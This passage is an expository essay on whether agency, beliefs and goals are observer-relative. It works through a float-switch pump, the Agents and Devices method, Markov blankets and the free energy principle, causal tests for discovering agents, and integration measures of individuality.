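agent: in state *x*, it takes the action *r*(*x*); after receiving the sensor value *s*, it moves to the state *u*(*x*, *s*)

environment: in state *y*, it responds to the action *a* with a new state and a sensor value, (*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *a*)

A cellar has a pump, and the water in it can be at level 0, 1, 2 or 3, where level 3 is a flood. At each step the water rises by one level if the pump is off and falls by one if it is on, within those limits. A float switch then signals "high" if the new level is 2 or 3, and "low" otherwise. The pump comes on after "high" and goes off after "low". If the pump is off and the water is at 1, the water rises to 2 and the pump comes on. The water then falls to 1 and the pump goes off, and the cycle repeats forever.

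The observer chooses a good set *G* of combined states (*x*, *y*), here those with the water below level 3. A *regulating set* *R* is a non-empty, forward-closed subset of *G*. The two states in the cycle, (off, 1) and (on, 2), form a regulating set, so the pump is a good regulator.

Next the observer attributes beliefs. A *belief map* *ψ* gives, for each state of the agent, the set of environment states that the agent considers possible. These beliefs have to change as a careful person's would. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in *B*, takes the action *a* and observes *s* can infer that the new state is in

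update(*B*, *a*, *s*) = {*y*′ : (*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *a*) for some *y* in *B*}.

The belief map is *consistent* if, for every *x* and *s*,

update(*ψ*(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*) ⊆ *ψ*(*u*(*x*, *s*)).

The symbol ⊆ means that the agent may forget. It can consider more states possible than the careful person would, but it can't rule out a state that the person would still allow.

A *normative map* *φ* gives, for each state of the agent, the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal. It need not meet any consistency condition. The agent is a *subjective good regulator* if *ψ*(*x*) ⊆ *φ*(*x*) for every agent state *x*, and *ψ*(*x*) is non-empty for at least one *x*. That is, every environment state the agent considers possible satisfies its goal, and its beliefs are consistent in at least one of its own states.

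The theorem is that the two kinds of regulation are equivalent. *R* is a regulating set for the good set *G* exactly when the agent counts as a subjective good regulator under these two maps:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*} and *φ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *G*}.

The proof matches up the conditions:

1. *R* is forward-closed if and only if *ψ* is consistent. Suppose that *R* is forward-closed and that the agent in state *x* considers *y* possible. Then (*x*, *y*) is in *R*, so the next pair, (*u*(*x*, *s*), *y*′), is in *R* too. This means that the agent in its new state considers *y*′ possible, as consistency requires. The same steps work in reverse.
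2. *R* is non-empty if and only if *ψ*(*x*) is non-empty for some *x*.
3. *R* lies inside *G* if and only if *ψ*(*x*) lies inside *φ*(*x*) for every *x*.

The beliefs are thus the regulating set written in another notation, and the goals are the good set. Attributing beliefs and goals to the pump adds nothing to what we already knew about its behavior.

### Three choices for the observer

Virgo and colleagues leave three choices to the observer: which system to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is doing it. The observer makes the third choice by picking a regulating set, which can change the beliefs attributed to the pump.

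| Regulating set | Belief when off | Belief when on |
|---|---|---|
| (off, 1) and (on, 2) | The level is 1 | The level is 2 |
| These two and (off, 0) | The level is 0 or 1 | The level is 2 |
| These three, (on, 0) and (on, 1) | The level is 0 or 1 | The level is 0, 1 or 2 |

In the first row, the pump is certain of the exact level, although its switch can't distinguish 0 from 1. The certainty comes from the observer, who has considered only the states in the cycle. The second row includes a case of forgetting. Suppose the pump is off, the level is 0 or 1, and the switch reports "low". A careful person would infer that the water has just risen from 0 to 1, but the pump still allows for both levels.

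The observer can also change the goal. Someone who draws water from the cellar might say that the pump's task is to keep the level above 0. The two-state cycle meets this goal too, so the same pump with the same beliefs can be preventing either a flood or a shortage. But the observer can't choose just any goal. If the good set contains only levels 0 and 1, there is no regulating set, because the pump always lets the water reach level 2 eventually.

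The definitions treat the two machines almost alike, so with small changes an observer could make the water the agent and attribute to it beliefs about the pump. The environment also doesn't have to be the actual one. If a pump still in its box would keep a certain cellar dry, the theorem allows an observer to attribute to the pump beliefs about that cellar.

### Doorstops and detectives

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues treat as having one state, one action and one sensor value. Whatever the good set *G* and regulating set *R* are, the doorstop can be interpreted as always believing that the world is in *R* and always wanting it to be in *G*. The belief can consistently stay the same forever because *R* is forward-closed. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation *trivial* because the beliefs, however complicated, don't vary with the doorstop's state.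 In contrast, clues and witnesses change a detective's state, and each state goes with a different list of suspects.

We could therefore count an interpretation as evidence of agency only if it is non-trivial. For the pump, this doesn't depend on which regulating set the observer chooses. At level 2, the cellar is safe if the pump is on but about to flood if it is off, so (off, 2) can't be in any regulating set. But (on, 2) is in all of them, because the pump always ends up in the cycle. Under every regulating set, then, the pump's beliefs when on differ from its beliefs when off.

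The observer's other choices still matter. If the observer accepts flooding, every combined state is good, and the pump can be given the trivial belief, in both of its states, that the water could be at any level. Conversely, a finer description can give a doorstop non-trivial beliefs. Suppose the doorstop is made of rubber and the door squeezes it whenever the wind blows. An observer who records whether the rubber is squeezed can say that the doorstop believes it is windy when squeezed and calm when not, and these beliefs are both consistent and true.

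A better way to separate the pump from the doorstop is the stricter requirement that every interpretation be non-trivial, instead of at least one. The rubber doorstop holds the door open whether or not its state matches the weather, so it also has a trivial interpretation and is excluded. The pump has no trivial interpretation as long as a flood counts as failure, because a pump that is off at the wrong moment lets the cellar flood. This requirement resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, since in both cases success has to depend on a match between the system and its surroundings. It also has the same weakness, because the observer still decides what counts as success. Virgo and colleagues say that the detective is "intertwined" with the environment, but they have not yet defined this exactly.

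### Requiring the best action

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set a stricter test. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while part of the problem's state is hidden from it. To interpret a machine as solving one, the observer invents the problem and assigns each of the machine's internal states a belief, which is a probability distribution over the problem's hidden states. The beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and the machine must always take the best action given its current belief. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, and the machine never receives the reward. Biehl and Virgo propose that an agent is a system together with such an interpretation.

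Their example is a machine whose state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the machine's probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. It takes action 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. They list the rewards for action 1 as 4 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, and for action 2 as 0 in state 1 and −3 in state 2. A machine that is certain of state 1 (*m* = 1) should then take action 1, but this one takes action 2. The interpretation works only if we treat the numbers as costs to minimize. This slip shows that the test does constrain which goals we can attribute, since the same machine with the same beliefs passes with one goal and fails with the opposite one.

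However, the consistency requirement limits the possible interpretations more than it limits which machines can be interpreted as agents. If the reward is always zero, all actions are still equally good. For a deterministic machine, an observer can also invent a problem in which the machine's action is always the single best one. The observer makes the hidden state a copy of the machine's own state and sets the reward to 1 for whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. The beliefs are consistent because the current state and the input determine the next state. Every deterministic machine is therefore an agent under some interpretation, as in McGregor and colleagues' result.

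### Comparing agents with devices

None of these tests checks whether the interpretation helps anyone predict what the system will do. Dennett excluded the lectern because interpreting it as an agent doesn't help with this. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this criterion into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal from which the observer works out the outputs. A neural network that plays Go well is a good candidate for an agent, because a mechanical description of it is a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The agent description works less well for a falling stone, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola.

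Their observer starts with a probability of ½ for each kind of description and applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

*M*<sub>g</sub> is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed actions, with each description weighted by its prior probability. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same average for the device descriptions. A set of descriptions that could fit any actions gets a low value because it spreads its probability over many actions that didn't happen.

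Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. Devices can be partly random, and the prior treats all probabilities of the four moves in each situation as equally likely. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, each with a prior probability of ¼. It makes a move other than the best one with probability *ε*, and the prior treats all values of *ε* as equally likely.

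The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The odds in the last column follow from the difference.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
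| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

Guessing each move with equal probability would score 1.39 per step, or 34.7 for the 25 steps in circles. The agent descriptions therefore predicted the circles worse than guessing would. For the random movement, guessing would score 138.6 and beat both kinds of description, so the "device" verdict doesn't mean much there.

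The method also handles the zero reward. Orseau and colleagues' agents choose at random between tied actions, so describing a system as an agent with zero reward amounts to guessing its actions at random. No behaviour contradicts that description, but any description that predicts the behaviour better will overtake it. In this respect, predictive gain limits the observer's choice of description.

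### Does prediction settle the matter?

The verdicts depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to the green one. The devices scored 64.49 and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.14 (lower is better), so the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agents' score improved to 30.30, and the odds for the same movements became about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent. Allowing switches was reasonable because people often change their minds halfway, but that reason came from knowledge of people rather than from the triangle's movements.

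An observer could do the same for the triangle that runs in circles by adding a fifth goal, to keep running in circles. A runner on a track has this goal, so it isn't absurd. If all five goals are equally likely, the agents' score falls from 37.48 to about 4.9, and the odds change from 290 million to 1 in favour of a device to about 500,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. McGregor and colleagues' theorem implies that a suitable goal exists for any deterministic behaviour. They therefore doubt that behaviour alone can separate agents from non-agents, and note that Orseau and colleagues start by assuming well-defined classes of each.

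The natural reply is to penalize complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues consider giving each description a prior weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is its length in bits in some programming language. A goal that lists thousands of actions then gets a tiny weight, for the same reason that Dennett refused to let one letter stand for a picture. This rules out the most contrived goals, but "keep running in circles" is not long, and its exact length depends on the language. Changing the language alters lengths by at most the length of a translation program. That makes little difference over a very long record but could determine the result for a record of 25 steps.

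Another difficulty remains however long the record is. A program that reads a goal and calculates the best actions is itself a device, so any agent description can be turned into a device description by including that program. This adds only a fixed length, and no behaviour, however long, can favour agents by more than that. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also counts computing time, which penalises device descriptions for planning. But agent descriptions still aren't penalised for it, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of a goal that takes *ℓ* bits to describe from 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup> to 2<sup>−2*ℓ*</sup>. For a 20-bit goal, this divides the weight by about a million. The correction is meant to prevent verdicts that seem wrong, and is not based on the observed behaviour.

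Evidence can still overcome a prior when two descriptions make different predictions. An observer who thinks that only one system in 10,000 is an agent would put the probability at about 9% that the triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is one. For the longer trip to the blue balloon, the probability would be 91%, and more evidence of the same kind would push it towards certainty. But if an agent description and a device description make exactly the same predictions, no evidence can change the odds between them. Predictive gain therefore limits what an observer can say about a system's behaviour, but the choice between a goal and a rule that produce the same behaviour depends on the prior and the language. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

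An observer could give up this freedom by insisting on the simplest description that predicts as well as possible. Cosma Shalizi's review of Dennett, *Brainchildren* in The Bactra Review, cites a proof by Shalizi and James Crutchfield that such a description is unique, apart from cases with zero probability. This description treats two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions. Brown and Jones could not both have found it. But they were looking for easy predictions rather than perfect ones, and the states in the unique description are not labeled with goals or beliefs. Shalizi declines to say what the proof implies for Dennett's position.

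Observers may have less freedom in interpreting complex systems than simple ones. Dennett notes that a thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the speed of a train, so its states need not be about temperature. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, it becomes harder to think of another setting in which its states would make sense. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though Dennett grants that others remain possible in principle.

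In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett explains what a goal can add in such cases. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything these responses share that sets them apart from the rest of its behaviour, so only the goal groups them together. The pump has one switch and one response to it, so the wiring already covers everything that the goal of preventing a flood would group together. However, the number of different responses a system has depends on its interface, and Orseau and colleagues' method starts from a "clearly identified system" whose inputs and outputs the observer already knows.

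## Attempts to find an agent's boundary in the dynamics

Several research programmes start from a description of a whole scene and apply a rule meant to pick out the agents in it, without specifying in advance where each agent's inputs and outputs are. Supporters of one programme speak of letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries", a phrase that Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues quote and dispute in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022).

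### Markov blankets

That programme uses an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning under uncertainty. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that screens off some variables from the rest. If *μ* stands for the inside, *η* for the outside and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

*p*(*μ*, *η* | *b*) = *p*(*μ* | *b*) *p*(*η* | *b*)

Once we know the state of a Markov blanket, we learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Suppose someone in a windowless room chooses their clothes by a thermometer that shows the temperature outdoors. The clothes and the weather are correlated, but the thermometer reading is a Markov blanket between them, so once we know the reading, also knowing the weather doesn't help us predict the clothes.

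Whether the thermometer reading is a Markov blanket depends on how finely the observer records it. Suppose the person in the room reads the thermometer to the degree, but the observer records only whether it is above or below 10°C. If the record is "above", learning that the weather is 25°C rather than 12°C still helps the observer predict what the person will wear, because a T-shirt is more likely at 25°C. The coarser record is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though the room and the thermometer are the same.

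Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows link each variable to the variables that depend on it. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and its children's other parents. In an example Bruineberg and colleagues adapt from Pearl, movement in a house can set off a burglar alarm, and so can a power surge. The surge is in the movement's blanket because, if the alarm is ringing, learning of a surge makes it less likely that anything moved.

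In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues Da Costa and Parr (2020) use this statistical tool to define a thing "stipulatively" by its Markov blanket, and divide the world into four groups of states.

| States | Not directly influenced by | Example for a bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| External | Internal states | The surrounding fluid |
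| Sensory | Internal states | The cell membrane |
| Active | External states | Filaments beneath the membrane |
| Internal | External states | The rest of the cell's contents |

The sensory and active states together form the blanket. According to the *free energy principle*, anything with such a blanket can be described as inferring what is outside it if it has reached a steady state, in which the probabilities of its states no longer change. Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. An observer can pair the two and treat the average internal state as a belief about the outside.

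Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that every living system has a Markov blanket. In a passage that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, they add that we can think of any system with a blanket as an "agent", perhaps a rudimentary one, that gathers evidence for its own existence.

The four groups also separate inert particles from active ones. Internal states can affect the outside only through active states. A particle without active states is therefore inert, though its surroundings may still change its interior. In an active particle, the interior and the surroundings can affect each other.

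### The soup and the hammer

Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) set out to show blankets forming by themselves in a simulated "primordial soup" of particles. Bruineberg and colleagues reconstruct the procedure:

1. Run the simulation until the soup is assumed to have settled.
2. Record which particles affect which others electrochemically.
3. Treat the eight most densely connected particles as internal.
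4. Find their parents, children and co-parents, which form the blanket.
5. Label a blanket particle sensory if external particles affect it, and active if they don't.

The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the forces in the simulation work only at short range. They also point out how much the modeller decided. The modeller left Newtonian forces out of the record in step 2, although the simulation includes them. A different threshold for what counts as an influence would produce a different network. The modeller also chose the number of internal particles, and the dynamics determined only which eight were the most densely connected.

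Their second example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and either a motor command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can set them off. The command and the hammer are therefore co-parents. If the command is an internal state of the patient, the hammer is in the patient's blanket and counts as a sensory state. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't solve the problem, because someone else could move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then be in the patient's blanket.

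Whether the hammer falls inside the blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. A modeller who thinks the diagram is too simple could add the tendon that the hammer stretches and the nerve that carries the resulting signal to the spine. The co-parent is then the nerve signal, and the hammer is outside the blanket, where it belongs. Bruineberg and colleagues add that there is no obvious place to stop, because we can always look for a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the last synapse.

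Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the literature has confused "Pearl blankets", which are part of a model, like the contour lines on a map, with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be part of the world, like mountains. In an earlier draft, they present this as a dilemma. Researchers can keep the original tool, which settles no philosophical question, or they can add metaphysical premises, in which case their philosophical conclusions depend mostly on those premises.

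*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the two readings are ends of a continuum. This seems right but incomplete. Map-makers choose the interval between contour lines, but the lines are still closer together where the ground is steeper. Similarly, if models of a cell that use different variables all place a blanket at the membrane, this is evidence about the cell. The commentary *There is no “inference within a model”*, however, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind lies wholly inside the head.

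Supporters of the programme also disagree about how far a blanket settles where an agent's boundary lies. *Multiscale integration* calls it the "evidential or existential boundary" that sets a thing apart, and gives the cell membrane as an example. But *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls drawing a blanket "essentially relative and variable", because an organism consists of blankets within blankets, such as one around the brain and another around the body. If both are real, the mathematics gives two boundaries, and we need some other reason to say which is the agent's.

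### Two definitions of a blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that the literature used two definitions of a blanket interchangeably. The first requires that the inside and the outside do not affect each other directly. The second requires that they are statistically independent at steady state, given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

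Their counterexamples are systems of linear equations with random noise, but a lamp between two rooms illustrates the idea. Suppose the lamp turns red or green at random each minute, and a screen in each room shows the colour that the lamp had a minute ago. Neither screen affects the other, so the lamp is a blanket by the first definition. But the screens always match, and the lamp's present colour gives no information about what they show. Given the lamp, the screens are still perfectly correlated, so the lamp is not a blanket by the second definition. (It becomes one if the observer also records its previous colour.)

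With the lamp disconnected, suppose the first screen changes colour at random each minute and the second shows the colour the first showed a minute ago. The first definition fails because one screen directly controls the other, but the second holds because their colours at any given moment are independent.

Friston and colleagues accept that neither definition implies the other, and reply that the free energy principle applies only where both hold. This removes the inconsistency but makes the principle less general, since anyone applying it to a system must first check that both definitions hold.

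Biehl and colleagues also argue that the original proof fails even where both conditions hold. The proof relies on the claim that the internal states alone can encode a probability distribution over the outside such that the system's behaviour takes the form of inference. They give a counterexample in which no such distribution exists. Friston and colleagues answer that the counterexamples have a different pattern of dependence from the one they now assume. Biehl and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the general idea, and they leave open whether someone could repair the proof.

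### Does a rock have an inside?

Another of Biehl and colleagues' results casts doubt on the labels "sensory" and "active". Under one published set of assumptions, the four groups of states form a chain, in which each group affects only its neighbours:

external – sensory – active – internal

The "sensory" states then have no direct effect on the inside, and the "active" states have none on the outside. Friston and colleagues treat this as a special case, but think it may be common where forces are short-range, as in the layers of a cell.

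But heat moves through a rock in the same way. It passes only between neighbours in the sequence of surrounding air, outer layer, second layer and core, so the air and the core do not directly influence each other. Both definitions of a blanket hold for these four temperatures if the air stays around a fixed average temperature and all four parts have the same heat capacity and undergo independent random disturbances of equal strength. The second layer then counts as "active" and the core as "internal", so the rock is an active particle by the test above.

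Some defenders of the approach exclude rocks by requiring an agent to have both a lasting boundary and an interior, as a living organism does. If you push the surface of a rock, the whole rock moves, so on their view a rock is all boundary. A cubic metre of air has an interior but no lasting boundary.

Critics object that we can draw a blanket at the rock's surface, since the inside is independent of the outside given the state of the surface. They are right mathematically, because in a perfectly rigid rock the surface fixes the position of everything inside, so the surroundings cannot add any information about it. To exclude the rock, the defenders must also require that the interior vary in ways the surface does not fix.

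Whether a rock meets this requirement depends on what the observer records. A push crosses a metre of rock in less than a thousandth of a second, but heat can take a day or more to reach the middle. An observer who records temperature will find an interior, because the middle is still warm from the day before, but one who records only movement will not.

The critics' other example is a black hole. It has a lasting boundary, and its surface does not reveal everything that has fallen in, so it seems to qualify as an agent. One defender tentatively accepts this and suggests that a black hole may be an agent whose actions are all internal. But a black hole is inert under the distinction between active and inert particles, because in general relativity nothing inside it can affect anything outside, so it has no active states. The formal test therefore classifies an ordinary rock as active and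 a black hole as inert, which is not the result a test of agency was meant to give.

A blanket also doesn't show which side is the agent. If we swap "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active", every condition still holds. Abel and colleagues found the same symmetry in their formal interface.

### Would it act differently?

A second approach relies on experiments. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a purpose-made plug, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent because the method considers only what a system actually does.

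Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (*D*), which affects its position (*X*), which affects whether it gets the cheese (*U*):

*D* → *X* → *U*

The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

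*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Going left gives the mouse a chance of 0.3, so it should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if someone changes the ice so that *p* = 0.25.

The diagram above shows only what causes what in a single trial. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism* for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for *X* is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for *U* is the usual location of the cheese, and the mechanism for *D* is the mouse's rule for choosing. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its rule has changed.

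| What the experimenter changes | Does the mouse's rule change? | What this indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The usual location of the cheese | Yes | The mouse responds to where the cheese is |
| The ice | Yes | The mouse responds to where its moves take it |
| The ice, when position no longer affects the chance of cheese | No | Position matters only as a means to the cheese |
| The usual location of the cheese, when the mouse's choice no longer affects its position | No | The mouse adapts only when its choice has an effect |

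The procedure therefore labels *D* a decision and *U* the goal it serves. An experiment can thus identify the goal as well as the agent, which a Markov blanket cannot do.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent makes the best available decision after every change and that nothing except a decision adapts for the sake of its effects. If the assumptions fail, the procedure can label something a decision when it isn't one. It can also miscount agents. For example, when a person and a robot share the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

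Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history the observer includes. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally is not.

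### Which variables does the experimenter include?

Kenton and colleagues call their results "frame-dependent". In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a manufacturer builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. Three modellers study this process using different sets of variables.

| Variables included | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
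| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a means in the first row, a decision in the second and a goal in the third. These results are compatible, because the first modeller can work out the other two by ignoring one variable. If people began to measure temperature on a new scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint, and the manufacturer would build a different thermometer from it. The first modeller attributes the change to the blueprint, but the second has no variable for the blueprint, so the thermometer itself seems to adapt.

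The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have two parts, a "critic" that predicts rewards and an "actor" that acts on those predictions. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, and add that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure finds any agents at all.

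They do restrict the choice of variables. An experimenter must be able to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. The values of a variable must cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another. These rules rule out badly defined variables, but all three lists for the thermometer satisfy them. As with Ashby's clock and dials, the experimenter supplies the list of variables and the experiment determines the rest.

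### Searching for the best boundary

If the result depends on the frame, a natural response is to try every frame and keep the best. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest this for semantic information. They describe the boundary, the timescale and the starting distribution as "subjective" choices of the scientist, but propose that we could choose them more objectively by looking for those that maximise a measure of semantic information. The search would then locate agents automatically. They write out the case of the starting distribution:

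*p*\* = argmax<sub>q</sub> Δ*V*(*q*)

Here Δ*V*(*q*) is the viability lost by scrambling the system's information when the starting distribution is *q*, and *p*\* is the distribution for which that loss is greatest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe *p*\* as the distribution that the system is "best fit for".

For example, suppose a creature always knows whether food is to its left or its right, and survives only if it goes to the correct side. If the food is on the left with probability *r*, the creature always survives with this information and survives with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)² without it. The information is therefore worth 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is greatest when *r* = ½. The result of the search is objective, but it describes a habitat where *r* = ½ and the information is worth ½. The creature may actually live where food is on the left 90% of the time and the information is worth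 only 0.18.

Searching for the highest score can also make it harder to exclude systems that are not agents, because it finds the conditions under which each system looks most like an agent. Hurricanes scored low when all of them were over warm sea, but the earlier mix of strong and weak storms gave their information a value of ¼. No starting distribution gives a higher value with those dynamics, so the search would select that mix.

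A search over boundaries can also rank a group of unrelated systems above any one of them. With negative entropy as the viability function, the values of information for independent systems add up. If the value is 5 bits for each of ten birds in ten separate woods, it is 50 bits for a boundary around all ten. We could divide the total by the number of birds, but only if we already knew where one bird ends and the next begins. A ratio such as the thermodynamic multiplier wouldn't increase with the number of birds, but ten identical birds would then tie with one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the question of which measure is best for finding agents to future work.

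### Patterns whose parts belong together

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) offers a measure that avoids grouping unrelated birds. It is based on the idea that every part of a genuine individual makes every other part more probable. Half a rabbit is much rarer than a whole one, so finding the front half makes it likely that the back half is there too.

To apply this, we divide a pattern into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

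integration = log<sub>2</sub> [ *p*(whole) / (*p*(part 1) × *p*(part 2) × …) ]

We then repeat this for every way of dividing the pattern into two or more parts and keep the lowest result, which Biehl calls *complete local integration*. The pattern counts as an entity if this value is above zero.

Suppose two lamps always show the same colour, which is red half the time. The probability that both are red is ½, but it would be ¼ if they were independent, so the integration of "both red" is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. If we add a third lamp that is red half the time regardless of the others, the probability that all three are red is ¼. Treating the pair and the third lamp as independent also gives ½ × ½ = ¼, so the integration is 0 bits and the three lamps are not an entity. Two unrelated birds are not an entity either, because their integration is also 0 bits.

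Biehl's patterns extend through time as well as space. This helps with cases such as gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. If two gliders collide and one emerges, a method that identifies objects separately at each moment cannot determine which of the two survived. Biehl notes that Friston's 2013 blankets have this problem. A pattern that covers the whole history specifies which earlier glider the later one continues. It can also occupy different cells at different times, as a moving organism does.

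The measure takes a lot of computation. There are nearly 52 trillion ways to divide a pattern with only 20 elements, so a large system would require approximations. It also tests for individuality rather than agency, and Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles pass. The thesis goes on to define action and perception for entities, but it does not define the pursuit of goals.

### Is the best frame free of frames?

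Biehl's measure does not require anyone to draw a boundary, but its result can depend on which variables we use to describe the same facts. We described the two matching lamps by the colour of each lamp. Suppose we instead record the colour of the first lamp and whether the lamps match. Each description can be worked out from the other. Because the lamps always match, the probability of "first lamp red, lamps match" is ½, which equals the product of the separate probabilities, ½ × 1. The integration is now 0 bits, so the pair no longer counts as an entity.

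One could reasonably object that the second description is unnatural, because a lamp has a particular location and "whether they match" does not. But this objection relies on a view about which variables are natural, and the measure was supposed to determine what the things are.

Searching over frames for the best boundary is an advance because it prevents an observer from adjusting the boundary case by case to get the verdict they want. The result is still relative to the measure, the variables and the range of frames searched. Finding the largest city in a country is similar. Someone has to decide whether "largest" refers to population or area and whether suburbs count, but after that nobody chooses the answer, and anyone can check it.

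The boundary's dependence on the observer's choices matters less if many choices give the same answer. If a city ranks first by population, area and number of households, calling it the largest hardly depends on the definition of "largest". Likewise, if Markov blankets, causal experiments and measures of integration all placed a boundary at the cell membrane for many reasonable lists of variables, it would be hard to argue that the observer had put it there. The comparison would be convincing only if researchers had chosen the measures before they knew the results.

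Agreeing on boundaries would not settle the standard of success. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's search requires a viability function to score boundaries, so the scores cannot determine which function to use. Maximising over viability functions as well would not help, because doubling any viability function doubles every score, and there would be no maximum.

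## Whether organisms set their own standard of viability

A search over boundaries needs a viability function, and one tradition in biology and philosophy holds that living things supply their own. On this view, an observer can discover what counts as success for a bacterium but doesn't decide it. If everyone who uses thermostats disappeared, 20°C would no longer be the right temperature for a room, but a bacterium would still fall apart without food.

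Barandiaran and colleagues support this with an argument about identity. A table, pen, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to treat them as one system. If every individual depended on an observer for its identity, the observer would need a second observer, the second would need a third, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore distinguish themselves from their surroundings.

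This argument assumes that whatever draws a boundary must itself be an individual in the full sense. A measuring program can draw a boundary without being one, so the regress might stop there. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some individuals define themselves. These might be people and not bacteria, so the case for bacteria has to come from how cells work.

### A cell that rebuilds itself

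In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including its boundary. In a cell, this works roughly as follows:

1. The membrane lets nutrients in and stops the cell's larger molecules from drifting away.
2. The molecules stay close enough together to react with one another.
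3. Some of these reactions make lipids, the fatty molecules that form the membrane.
4. The new lipids replace those that the membrane loses, so it continues to hold the molecules together.

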